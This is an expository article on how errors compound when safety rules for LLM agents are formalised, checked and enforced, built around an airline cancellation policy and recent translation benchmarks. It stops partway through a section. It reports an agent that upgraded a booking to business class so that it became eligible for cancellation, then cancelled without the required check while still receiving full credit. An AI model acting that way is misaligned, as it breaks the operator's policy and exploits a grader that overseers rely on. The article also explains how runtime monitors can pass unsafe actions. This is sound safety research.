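# How errors compound when safety rules for LLM agents are specified, verified and enforced

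## The three stages and what has to go right at each

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record, sending an email or issuing a refund, as well as writing text. It acts through tools, which are functions in other software, each with a name and a set of arguments. Companies use agents in customer service, software engineering and other work where actions can be hard to undo and staff usually follow written rules about what they may do and in what order. One way to hold an agent to those rules is to use formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how a system can behave. Someone restates each rule in a language with an exact meaning, a program checks the agent's behaviour against it, and other software intervenes when the behaviour breaks the rule.

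### Plans and traces

A plan is the finite sequence of actions that an agent proposes, $\pi = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$. A trace is the record of what the agent did. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking agents against rules, represents a trace as a list of triples $(a_i, \vec{x}_i, r_i)$ containing the tool, its arguments and the result. A plan doesn't contain results, so if one of its steps is "check whether the passenger has flown", the answer appears only in the trace.

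The same request can lead to different plans because a language model normally picks each piece of its output at random from a probability distribution. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, for a total of 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Yagubyan compared two runs by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. The average similarity was 0.87. For the tools' arguments, measured as the overlap between two runs at the same step, it was 0.69. Agents completed 90.2% of tasks correctly where the sequence of tools was steady and 61.2% where it was not. Variation in the arguments made no measurable difference to correctness,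 and much of it was harmless rewording of search queries and dates. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and the figures may not apply to newer ones.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and the customer's wording changes from run to run. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. One safe run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe, which is the practical reason for checking each plan or action as it comes.

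### Three questions

The work of holding an agent to a rule divides into three stages, and each of them answers a question.

- Specification: what is the rule?
- Verification: does this plan satisfy it?
- Enforcement: what happens if it does not?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research on this pipeline, adds the condition that an enforcement intervention must make the whole task safe, not only stop one action.

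In specification, the formal rule has to mean what the people who wrote the original rule meant, and its terms have to correspond to data that a program can read. In verification, the checker should accept a plan only if it satisfies the formal rule, and the check has to finish in time to be useful. Enforcement has to stop the unsafe action and still leave the agent a safe way to finish the task, because a customer whose legitimate request is refused has not been served.

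### A rule for cancelling flights

The airline in τ-bench has a written policy on cancellations, and He and colleagues reduce part of it to two requirements. Put together, they read:

> An agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has flown no part of it, and only within 24 hours of booking.

We assume for now that the airline intends exactly this. The part about flown flights concerns order in time, which linear temporal logic (LTL) can express formally. Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 for traces that never end. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi presented a version for finite traces, LTL$_f$, which has the same syntax and suits agents better because their runs end.

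An LTL formula combines predicates, which are true or false at each step of a trace, with temporal operators, which connect the steps. Let $\text{cancel}_r$ be true at a step where the agent cancels reservation $r$, and let $\text{clear}_r$ be true at a step where a check on $r$ returns the answer that the passenger has flown none of its flights. The basic temporal operator here is "until". *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) defines $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ to hold on a finite trace if $\psi$ is true at some step and $\varphi$ is true at every step before it. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) derives "eventually" and "always" from "until". "Eventually $\psi$", written $\mathsf{F}\psi$, is $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$, which means that $\psi$ holds at some step of the trace. "Always $\varphi$", written $\mathsf{G}\varphi$, is $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$, which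 means that there is no step at which $\varphi$ fails.

"Until" alone is slightly too strong for the airline, because $\psi$ has to come true at some point, and an agent that never cancels anything has no need to check. The right operator is "weak until", $\mathsf{W}$, with which, as *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) puts it, $\varphi$ may also simply hold to the end of time. For every reservation $r$, the rule is then

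$$(\neg\text{cancel}_r)\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{clear}_r \;\equiv\; \big((\neg\text{cancel}_r)\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{clear}_r\big)\,\lor\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{cancel}_r$$

This means that either the agent does not cancel $r$ before a check has cleared it, or it never cancels $r$ at all. The 24-hour requirement needs only "always" and is written $\mathsf{G}(\text{cancel}_r \rightarrow \text{recent}_r)$, where $\text{recent}_r$ is true while the booking is no more than 24 hours old. "Eventually" is for duties that fall due later. For example, in another set of tasks in He and colleagues' tests, an agent that writes a file must afterwards read it back, $\mathsf{G}(\text{write} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{read})$.

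He and colleagues do not use LTL for the airline. They state the same requirement directly over tool calls:

$$\forall c:\text{Cancel-Resv}.\;\exists c':\text{No-Flown}.\;\; c' \prec c \,\land\, c'.\text{rid} = c.\text{rid} \,\land\, c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

Every call $c$ to the cancellation tool requires an earlier ($\prec$) call $c'$ to the flown-status tool that concerned the same reservation number (rid) and returned "true", meaning that no flight has departed with the passenger on it. This one formula covers all reservations, whereas the LTL version needs a copy for each.

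Here are two plans for the request "cancel reservation RES123", adapted from He and colleagues' example, with the results the tools would return:

| Step | Plan that satisfies the rule | Plan that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get-Resv(RES123) → booking details | Get-Resv(RES123) → booking details |
| 2 | No-Flown(RES123) → true | Hours-Diff(booking time, now) → 12 |
| 3 | Hours-Diff(booking time, now) → 12 | Cancel-Resv(RES123) → cancelled |
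| 4 | Cancel-Resv(RES123) → cancelled | |

In the left-hand plan $\text{clear}_r$ becomes true at step 2, with no cancellation before it, so the "until" half of the formula holds. In the right-hand plan $\text{clear}_r$ is never true and $\text{cancel}_r$ is true at step 3, so both halves fail. The booking is twelve hours old in both plans, so both meet the 24-hour requirement. The cancellation tool would not stop the right-hand plan, because it cancels the booking whether or not the agent has checked. The left-hand plan is safe only because the check returned "true". If it had returned "false", the agent would have had to stop at step 2, so a plan written in advance needs a branch at that point. A program verifies such a plan in the stage before execution.

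### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

A formula is syntactically valid if a program can parse it as a formula of the language. It is semantically correct if it means what the written rule was intended to mean. Software can check syntax instantly, but semantic correctness depends on an intention that exists only in people's heads and in ordinary prose.

A small error in the formula for the airline rule can make it wrong even though it still parses. If $\mathsf{U}$ replaces $\mathsf{W}$, the formula fails on every conversation in which the agent answers a question about baggage and cancels nothing. If the formula omits $c'.\text{rid} = c.\text{rid}$, an agent can check one reservation and cancel another without violating it.

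Even careful review can miss such slips. Besides bookings less than 24 hours old, the full τ-bench policy allows the cancellation of any business-class reservation, any flight the airline has itself cancelled, and any economy reservation with travel insurance if the passenger is cancelling for health or weather reasons. He and colleagues had a language model draft their formal version and then went through the policy by hand, clause by clause. Yet the formula they list accepts any reservation whose insurance field reads "yes", whatever the reason for cancelling, so an insured economy passenger who had merely changed her mind could cancel. One of their sample plans does check the reason, so the condition seems to have been in the policy they used but left out of the formula, unless the printed formula is abbreviated.

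That would be a false pass, in which the system accepts an unsafe plan or action. A false block is the rejection of a safe one. If a programmer mistook the short 24-hour rule for the whole policy, the system would refuse a business-class passenger's cancellation on the third day after booking, although the airline allows it. Both errors are judged against the rule as intended, so a checker can give a false pass even when it works correctly. False blocks are more likely to be found, because a passenger who is wrongly refused will probably complain, while one who wrongly receives a cancellation and a refund has no reason to.

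### Counting safe successes

Whether an agent finished its task and whether it kept the rules are separate facts about a run. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, combine them in the safe success rate (SSR):

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i)$$

For each of $n$ tasks, $R_i$ is 1 if the database ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise, and $V_i$ is 1 if the agent committed at least one safety violation during the task and 0 otherwise. A task adds to the sum only if $R_i = 1$ and $V_i = 0$. The plain success rate is the average of $R_i$ alone, and it exceeds the safe success rate by the rate of unsafe success. Conformance is the share of runs that satisfy the formal specification, whether or not the specification is right.

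Imagine ten requests to cancel a reservation, all of them legitimate, and a formal rule from which the programmer has left out the matching reservation number:

| Tasks | What the agent did | Task success | Satisfies formal rule | Satisfies intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Checked the reservation, then cancelled it | yes | yes | yes |
| 5–6 | Cancelled the right reservation without checking | yes | no | no |
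| 7 | Checked one reservation, then cancelled the right one unchecked | yes | yes | no |
| 8–9 | Gave up and cancelled nothing | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | Cancelled the wrong reservation without checking | no | no | no |

Task success and conformance are both 70%, but only tasks 1 to 4 are safe successes, so SSR is 40%. An evaluator who used the faulty formal rule to identify violations would also count task 7 as a safe success and report an SSR of 50%. An agent that gave up on all ten tasks would have 100% conformance and an SSR of 0%.

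Real agents show the same spread. He et al. ran GPT-5.4-mini without any safeguard on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It completed 48% of them, conformed on 64%, and did both on 34%. In one of the unsafe successes, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether the passenger had flown. The benchmark gave full credit because the final database was correct. Yao et al. had warned that a correct final database may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run. Sometimes the answer key is also wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set reports known problems with grading or task descriptions in 24 of its 50 tasks. The accuracy of an SSR therefore depends on correct judgements of both success and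 violation.

### The claim at issue

A check is sound if it passes only plans that satisfy the formal specification. Dantas and colleagues claim that, across the field, a sound check of a wrong rule gives false assurance and later stages inherit the mistake. For example, if the rule omits the requirement that reservation numbers match, a plan verifier accepts a plan that checks one reservation and cancels another, because the plan satisfies the formula. A runtime monitor using the same formula allows the cancellation, enforcement never begins because no check has failed, and conformance is measured at 100%. A more powerful verifier would not fix this, because it would still be checking the wrong rule. The later stages inherit the mistake when they share a formula, as in He and colleagues' system, where the plan verifier and the monitor use one set of specifications. A human reviewer, or a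 test that compares the agent's behaviour with the original policy, might still catch the error. How far the claim holds therefore depends on how often formal rules are wrong, in which direction, and whether any later check is independent enough to detect the error.

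## Turning a written rule into a formal one

In recent tests, the strongest language models wrote a correct formula for between 73% and 97% of English sentences. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of sentences, with each sentence paired with a reference formula in LTL. An answer counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference. A program can decide this for LTL, so correct answers could differ from the reference in form.

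| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 678 commands to a robot that visits places, moves objects and takes photos | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| 1,992 sentences about colours, with one temporal operator inside another | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands to a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% |

A company's policy is probably harder to translate than most of these test sentences. Schön and colleagues gave the models single sentences and the predicates to choose from, whereas a policy can run to pages and its translator has to work out which predicates it needs. A policy also contains many rules. If a translator had a 97.2% chance of getting each rule right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all the rules right in a ten-rule policy would be about 75%. Each model had only one run, so differences of a point or two between them mean little.

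### The policy text and the tool definitions

Formalizing a policy starts with the policy's text and the definitions of the agent's tools. The airline's tools include Get-Resv, No-Flown, Hours-Diff and Cancel-Resv, and each definition lists the tool's arguments and the result it returns. These definitions determine which terms the formal rules can use, because a formal rule is useful only if it refers to actions and data that some program can observe.

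*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains why this vocabulary is less stable for agents than for older software. A phone's operating system offers apps a fixed list of permissions, whereas agents combine tools as they go and may open any web address. If the airline's agent could also run commands on a company server, it might cancel a booking without calling Cancel-Resv, so a rule about Cancel-Resv would not apply.

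Some words in a policy are also hard to define exactly. The paper's examples are "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on context. When an insured passenger cancels, a formal rule can require the "reason" field to contain the word "weather", but a person or a model still has to decide whether a passenger whose train is stuck in snow has a weather reason.

### Choosing a formal language

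LTL expresses order in time. Its predicates are only true or false, so it can't compare the reservation number in one call with the number in another. It also measures time in steps rather than hours, so the 24-hour requirement had to go inside the predicate $\text{recent}_r$, which another program computes. Metric temporal logic extends LTL with durations.

First-order rules over traces, such as the one He and colleagues wrote for the airline, can make that comparison and can also require one call's argument to equal another call's result. Because these rules can express more than LTL, no program can decide for every set of them whether the set contradicts itself, although this is always possible for LTL formulas. Checking one finished trace is still simple, because it contains a finite number of calls.

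PDDL describes what actions do, so that a planner can search for a sequence that reaches a goal. Each action has preconditions, facts it makes true (add) and facts it makes false (del). In the notation of Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, an action $a$ changes the state $s$ to

$$\gamma(s,a) = (s - \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

The airline rule becomes a precondition of cancelling:

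```
(:action no-flown
  :parameters (?r)
  :effect (clear ?r))

(:action cancel-resv
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (and (clear ?r) (recent ?r))
  :effect (cancelled ?r))
```

If "clear" is false at the start, only the check can make it true, so every valid plan puts the check before the cancellation. But the description wrongly assumes that the check always clears the reservation, because actions in STRIPS, the basic form of PDDL used here, have one fixed effect. A planner would therefore plan to cancel a booking that the passenger has already used, and another component would have to check the real result. STRIPS also doesn't represent time, so "recent" never expires. Extensions of PDDL add uncertain effects, durations and constraints on the whole plan.

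Authorization languages deal with a narrower question, which is whether a given user may perform a given action on a given object. Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon, decides each request from those three items and whatever data accompanies them:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Cancel-Resv", resource)
when { context.hoursSinceBooking <= 24 };
```

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, which is a safe default. But each decision depends only on the current request, so Cedar can't express "only after checking" by itself. Another program has to record that the check took place and returned "true" and send that fact with the request, so the ordering rule is only as reliable as that program.

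This limit matters because companies already use Cedar for agents. In Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, a developer can describe a policy in English and receive a draft in Cedar. A developer who typed in the airline rule would need to make sure Cedar received a record of the check. Otherwise the draft would have to leave out half of the rule or refer to data that doesn't exist, even if it looked accurate.

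### Translating the text

Many of the rules that people write have the same few shapes, such as "never A", "A only after B" and "whenever A, then later B". One method of translation keeps a catalogue of these patterns, each with a ready-made formula. For the airline rule it works as follows:

1. The translator matches the sentence to a pattern. "Cancel only after checking" fits "A only after B", whose formula is $(\neg A)\,\mathsf{W}\,B$.
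2. It fills the slots from a list of predicates, with $\text{cancel}_r$ for $A$ and $\text{clear}_r$ for $B$.
3. A fixed program writes out $(\neg\text{cancel}_r)\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{clear}_r$.

NL2LTL, a Python package that Fuggitti and Chakraborti released in 2023, uses a language model to match a rule to a pattern and fill in the slots. Its default patterns come from DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, and users can add their own. The template supplies the operators, so nobody can mistakenly type "until" for "weak until". The model can still pick the wrong pattern or swap the slots. Swapped slots would give $(\neg\text{clear}_r)\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{cancel}_r$, which forbids a successful check before the cancellation.

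A catalogue also puts a ceiling on accuracy. Let $E$ be the event that the catalogue can express the intended formula. Schön and colleagues point out that

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(E)\,P(\text{correct} \mid E) \le P(E)$$

They built a translator of this kind from a small classifier, with 421 million parameters in its released form, that generates no text and only answers questions such as which place the robot must avoid. Eight patterns could express the intended formulas for 674 of the 678 robot commands, so $P(E)$ was 99.4%. The translator got 80.0% of the commands right, which means nearly all of its errors were wrong choices rather than missing patterns. $P(E)$ was high partly because they designed the catalogue after looking at the reference formulas. For the rover, whose catalogue was designed to cover every command, the translator got 95.4% right, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 97.2%.

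A second method shows its working to the user. In nl2spec, a tool that Cosler, Hahn and colleagues published in 2023, a language model writes a formula together with a list that pairs phrases of the rule with pieces of the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, describe how a user can correct one of these sub-translations and have the model try again, without rewriting the whole formula. For the airline the list might look like this:

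| Phrase | Piece of the formula |
|---|---|
| "cancel a reservation" | $\text{cancel}_r$ |
| "checking that the passenger has flown no part of it" | $\text{clear}_r$ |
| "only after" | $(\neg\text{cancel}_r)\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{clear}_r$ |

The last row contains the "until" mistake. The user changes $\mathsf{U}$ to $\mathsf{W}$, the tool puts the corrected row into its next request to the model, and the model writes a new formula. This makes errors easier to find, but the user still has to know how the two operators differ, and an airline's policy staff probably do not.

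A translator can also split the requirement into parts and build the formula one level at a time. Schön and colleagues' second translator starts with an empty position and chooses a symbol for it. For the airline rule, the first choice should be $\mathsf{W}$, which opens a position on either side. The next pass should put $\neg$ on the left and $\text{clear}_r$ on the right, and the last should put $\text{cancel}_r$ under the $\neg$. This method handles nested rules that no catalogue has a pattern for, and it translated 66.3% of the colour sentences correctly. However, an early mistake affects everything below it. If the first choice is "and" instead of $\mathsf{W}$, no later choice can restore the order between checking and cancelling.

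After translation, a parser checks the formula's syntax. If it finds an error, the system sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. Some systems prevent such errors by letting the model choose only symbols that the grammar allows at that point. A type check can go a little further and reject, for example, a rule that tests whether a passenger's name is greater than 100. Syntax errors are now a minor problem, and Newcomb and Ochoa counted only two in 450 formulas.

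### Rules for a domain and rules for one request

He and colleagues formalized and reviewed the airline's policy once, then applied the result to every conversation. Review therefore takes little work per conversation, but a mistake that survives it, such as their missing condition on insured cancellations, is repeated for every customer it concerns.

Other systems write a new specification for each request. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, present VeriSafe Agent, which checks an agent that operates phone apps. An app's developer first defines the states that matter, such as the details of a restaurant booking, which takes about five to ten lines of code per state. When a user makes a request, GPT-4o turns it into rules of the form "if all these conditions hold, this action may happen". Logicians call such rules Horn clauses.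 For the request "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", the main rule is

$$\text{RestaurantInfo}(\text{name}=\text{R}) \land \text{ReserveInfo}(\text{date}=\text{Today},\ \text{time}<19{:}00,\ \text{available}=\text{True}) \rightarrow \text{Reserve}$$

The system checks the rules' syntax and types, then has one model translate them back into English and another compare the translation with the request. It can also reuse parts of earlier specifications that worked.

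Lee and colleagues tested this on 300 instructions for 18 apps. Half came with a sequence of actions that carried them out. In the other half, the researchers had changed a detail of the instruction so that the actions no longer matched it. The system judged 94.3% to 98.33% correctly, depending on the version. These figures measure the accuracy of the whole checker, not of the translation alone, because a faulty rule can still produce the right verdict. For example, a rule that omits the booking time will still catch an agent that chooses the wrong restaurant.

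*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) also starts from the user's request but translates it twice. A language model first writes the goal and its constraints as a single formula in Prolog, a programming language based on Horn clauses. Another model then expands the goal into steps with preconditions and postconditions. If the syntax is wrong, the first model gets up to three more tries. The paper's own example, "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000," shows how a condition can get lost between the two translations. The first formula includes the $1,000 threshold, but in the steps printed in the paper, the transfer requires only that the agent know the balance, and no step compares the balance with $1,000. An agent that followed these steps could transfer the money from an account holding $600, unless the user objected when the system asked for confirmation.

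On 144 tasks with simulated tools, RefineAct reduced the share of runs with a safety failure from 77% to 39% and raised the average helpfulness score from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. GPT-4o did the scoring, and the paper names o1 as the agent's model in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Failures remained more common in finance, at 47%. Batole and colleagues think the translation may miss intermediate conditions there, such as proof that the user owns the account.

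A specification for one customer's request can't replace the airline's policy, because the request doesn't contain that policy. A translator could use "cancel RES123" to derive a rule that stops the agent from cancelling RES132 by mistake, but it could not derive the rule about flown flights, which protects the airline. A careful system would need both the specification and the policy, because the policy doesn't identify the booking this customer wants to cancel.

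A specification that exists for only one conversation goes unreviewed unless the user reviews it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that systems which translate policies automatically usually do so with a single call to a language model, without validating the result. The paper considers a translation correct if the written and formal policies allow the same actions in every state the system can reach. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, no program can check this directly, and any automatic judgement of it is uncertain. The problem gets harder when the task, and therefore the policy, changes partway through a conversation.

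### How translations go wrong

Some translation errors make the system too permissive and others make it too strict, and this difference matters more to the airline than the error rate. The examples below assume the simplified cancellation rule unless they mention the full policy.

| Error | Airline example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong temporal operator | $\mathsf{G}(\text{cancel}_r \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{clear}_r)$ lets the agent check after cancelling | False pass |
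| Wrong scope | $\mathsf{G}\,\text{recent}_r$ applies the 24-hour limit to every action, so the agent can't even look up an older booking | False block |
| Dropped exception | The 24-hour limit omits the full policy's exception for flights that the airline itself cancelled | False block |
| Unstated assumption | The translator assumes that the booking time and the current time are in the same time zone | Either |
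| Ambiguity settled the wrong way | Two people share a reservation, and the rule checks only whether the one who is asking has flown | False pass |
| Rule left out | The formal policy contains the rule on flown flights but not the 24-hour limit | False pass |

VeriSafe Agent's restaurant rule assumes the date is "today", which is sensible but wasn't in the request. If the customer had been discussing Saturday, the rule would wrongly block a booking for that day.

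Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment gives some idea of how common such errors are. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to translate 15 requirements from real software documents into LTL, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83% correct on a single attempt, and GPT-5-mini did worst, with 63%. The models had to invent their own predicates, which may be one reason these scores are below most in Schön and colleagues' tests, though the models were also older. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest that supplying the predicates in advance may help.

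Some of the wrong formulas had more than one fault. Part of the requirement was missing in 32, a predicate was badly formulated in 29, and a temporal operator was missing in 18. In 23, the formula could come out true when the behaviour violated the requirement, which is a false pass.

The errors were far from evenly spread. Two of the 15 requirements account for about two-fifths of all the wrong formulas, and both concern permissions. One allows a manual override except under two named conditions. The models often wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". This sounds right, but it doesn't forbid the override when one of the conditions does hold. Only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct. The same mistake in the airline's 24-hour rule would look like this:

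$$\text{intended: } \mathsf{G}(\text{cancel}_r \rightarrow \text{recent}_r) \qquad \text{reversed: } \mathsf{G}(\text{recent}_r \rightarrow \text{permitted}_r)$$

An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. If a booking is three days old, $\text{recent}_r$ is false, so the agent can cancel the booking without violating the reversed formula.

Under the other difficult requirement, only the person who started a call may talk and other users may only listen. Only 27% of attempts were correct, and many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. All 30 attempts succeeded on a requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens. Newcomb and Ochoa had rated it as hard, but its wording closely follows the structure of an LTL formula. This suggests that company policies will be hard to translate, because they consist largely of permissions,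 exceptions and roles. Fifteen requirements are too few to support a general error rate, but the pattern is plausible.

Repeating the translation helps only with some errors. When Lee and colleagues had VeriSafe Agent judge 50 difficult cases several times and took a majority vote, the accuracy of its basic version rose from 88% with one attempt to 96% with five. Many of its mistakes therefore didn't recur in most attempts. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, four of the six models never got the override requirement right in five attempts, and a vote can't correct a misreading that a model makes nearly every time. Variation between attempts isn't a reliable sign of error either. GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the six, was also the least likely to repeat a formula in the same form, and it often wrote the same condition in different ways.

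### The Planetarium figures

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field because of a much lower figure. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were correct on one benchmark. Both numbers come from Planetarium, which Zuo and colleagues built in 2024 to test whether language models can describe planning problems. Each of its 145,918 items pairs an English description with correct PDDL. The problems involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The model receives the description and the definitions of the actions, and must write the objects, the starting state and the goal in PDDL.

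Many different files can describe the same problem, so Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm to compare them:

1. It turns the starting state and the goal of each file into graphs, with a node for every object and every fact.
2. It adds to each goal any fact that must be true once the goal is reached. If the goal gives every block a place, for instance, the robot's arm must be empty.
3. It looks for a one-to-one matching of the objects under which the two files' graphs are the same.

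GPT-4o's output was parseable in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but correct in only 24.8%. "Solvable" means that some plan reaches the stated goal, even if that goal is wrong. If a customer asked to cancel RES123 and the model wrote the goal as cancelling RES132, a planner would find a valid plan for cancelling the wrong booking. The best model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 that Zuo and colleagues had trained on the task, was correct in 34.2% of cases.

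These figures are poor evidence about safety rules today, because they describe 2024 models that were asked to set out a puzzle's starting position and goal, not to state what an agent must never do. Much of the failure also came from models adding types to objects in two of the three domains, where the definitions have none. Accuracy rose a great deal when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. Claude Opus 5.5's scores on LTL suggest that current models translate much better, but the tests and languages differ, so comparing the scores can't show how much better.

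The gap between valid and correct output also appears outside PDDL. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes an LTL translator that combines a neural network with grammar constraints and automatic repair. Of its outputs, 93.7% had correct syntax, and 86.2% also passed checks that the formula was satisfiable and not trivial. Only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula, so at least 58% passed all three automatic checks but had the wrong meaning. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, scored about 15% on the same equivalence test with five examples in the prompt.

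## Testing whether the formal rule means what was intended

The automatic checks on NeuroNL2LTL's output missed so many errors because they examined each formula alone, and a formula doesn't record what its author wanted. A program can prove that two formulas agree, or find a case where they differ, but it can't compare a formula with the airline's intention in this way, because the intention isn't a formula. A test of meaning therefore needs a reference to compare the formula with, such as a person's reading, a labelled example or a second translation, and it can be no more reliable than that reference.

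Often there is little text to check the formal rule against. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Only seven included rules definite enough to check. In 49 the agent received no safety rules at all, and in 19 it received only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without a definition of the word. No single rule fits the answers one benchmark expected, because in one task the agent was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, a question about whether a sales lead was qualified, and in another it was supposed to answer almost the same question.

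### Reading the formula

The most direct test is for an expert to compare the formal rules with the policy, clause by clause. He and colleagues also checked that every rule about changing the database had at least one formal counterpart if a program could enforce the rule from the tool calls. This coverage check finds rules that the translator left out, but it doesn't find a counterpart that lacks a condition, as the airline's insurance formula apparently did.

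The reviewer also has to read the formal language correctly. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports surveys of how people understand LTL, including people who already wrote it in Electrum, a language for modelling software. Of the three kinds of question, turning English into LTL caused the most trouble. One common misconception is to take "until" for "weak until". It can hide even in a correct answer, such as

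$$(x\;\mathsf{U}\;y) \land \mathsf{F}\,y$$

The second half is redundant because "until" already guarantees that $y$ will happen. Someone who adds it probably thinks "until" doesn't guarantee this. A reviewer with that belief would approve $(\neg\text{cancel}_r)\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{clear}_r$ for the airline, and so would a second reviewer who shared it. The Electrum users had instructions to check only their syntax, so people with better tools might make fewer mistakes.

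### Labelling example traces

A person who can't read LTL can still say whether an agent did something wrong in a particular run. The tester collects traces, labels each one as allowed or forbidden, and checks the formula against them. If the formula and the label disagree on a trace, one of them is wrong.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates this for agents that follow company manuals. One language model writes the formulas, and another writes traces from the manual and labels them. A program then compares the labels with the formulas' verdicts and sends disagreements back. The first model can contest a label by citing the manual, and a third model settles any remaining disputes. Anand and colleagues treat final agreement as some evidence, but not proof, that the formulas fit the manual. All three models read the same manual and may misread it in the same way.

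Testing with traces also misses cases that nobody thought to include. In MENTOR's main example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before booking and may not book a flight of less than 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops without booking anything satisfies both rules. The tester discovers the missing rule only by including a trace in which the agent gives up and labelling it as a failure.

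### Contradiction and vacuity

A solver can check the rules for contradictions without being given the airline's intent. It searches for a run that satisfies every rule, and if there is none, at least one rule must be wrong. For rules like the airline's, this check is too easy to pass, because a run in which the agent cancels nothing satisfies them all. Suppose a mistranslated clause allowed cancellation only when more than 24 hours had passed since booking. Together with the 24-hour limit, it would forbid every cancellation, yet the solver would find no contradiction. The rules would hold vacuously, meaning only because their condition, a cancellation, never occurs.

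To detect whether the rules forbid every cancellation, the solver has to look for a run that satisfies them and contains a cancellation. It can also look for a cancellation that the rules forbid, because a rule that forbids none has no effect. Both searches are quick, but they catch only rules that could not be right under any policy. If the translator wrote 48 hours instead of 24, the rule would still pass both checks.

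### Translating the rule back

Translating the formula back into English lets the airline's policy staff compare it with the original. The comparison is still a matter of judgement, so Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, added a step that a solver can decide. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
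2. It translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. It translates that English into a second formula, without seeing the first.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

If the two formulas differ, a model reads all four texts, decides which translation went wrong first and explains why. The system repairs that translation, redoes the later ones and checks again, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 rules from the Texas traffic code and 77 from the state's wildlife code. The table gives the share of rules for which the two formulas agreed.

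| Rules and model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at locating the fault. It identified the first translation as the source in 83% of traffic diagnoses and 97% of wildlife diagnoses, largely because it was prompted to check that step first. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

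These percentages measure how often the two formulas agree, not how often the first formula, the one somebody would use, is correct. The second formula comes from the back-translation, not from the original rule, so if steps 2 and 3 worked perfectly, the two formulas would always agree, however wrong the first one was. For example, if the first translation drops a condition, the back-translation and the second formula will normally lack it too. Repairing the third step can also produce agreement, but it leaves the first formula unchanged, and Claude put the fault in that step in more than half of its diagnoses.

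Agreement carries some information, perhaps because rules that are hard to translate once are hard to translate again. A separate language model compared each original rule with its back-translation and classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 29% of those whose formulas didn't. One of the researchers, without knowing the solver's verdicts, also checked 25 of Claude's formulas and found a small error in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed. So most of the failures in this small sample were false alarms.

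### Two tests of a flawed airline rule

Suppose a translator leaves the matching reservation number out of the airline rule:

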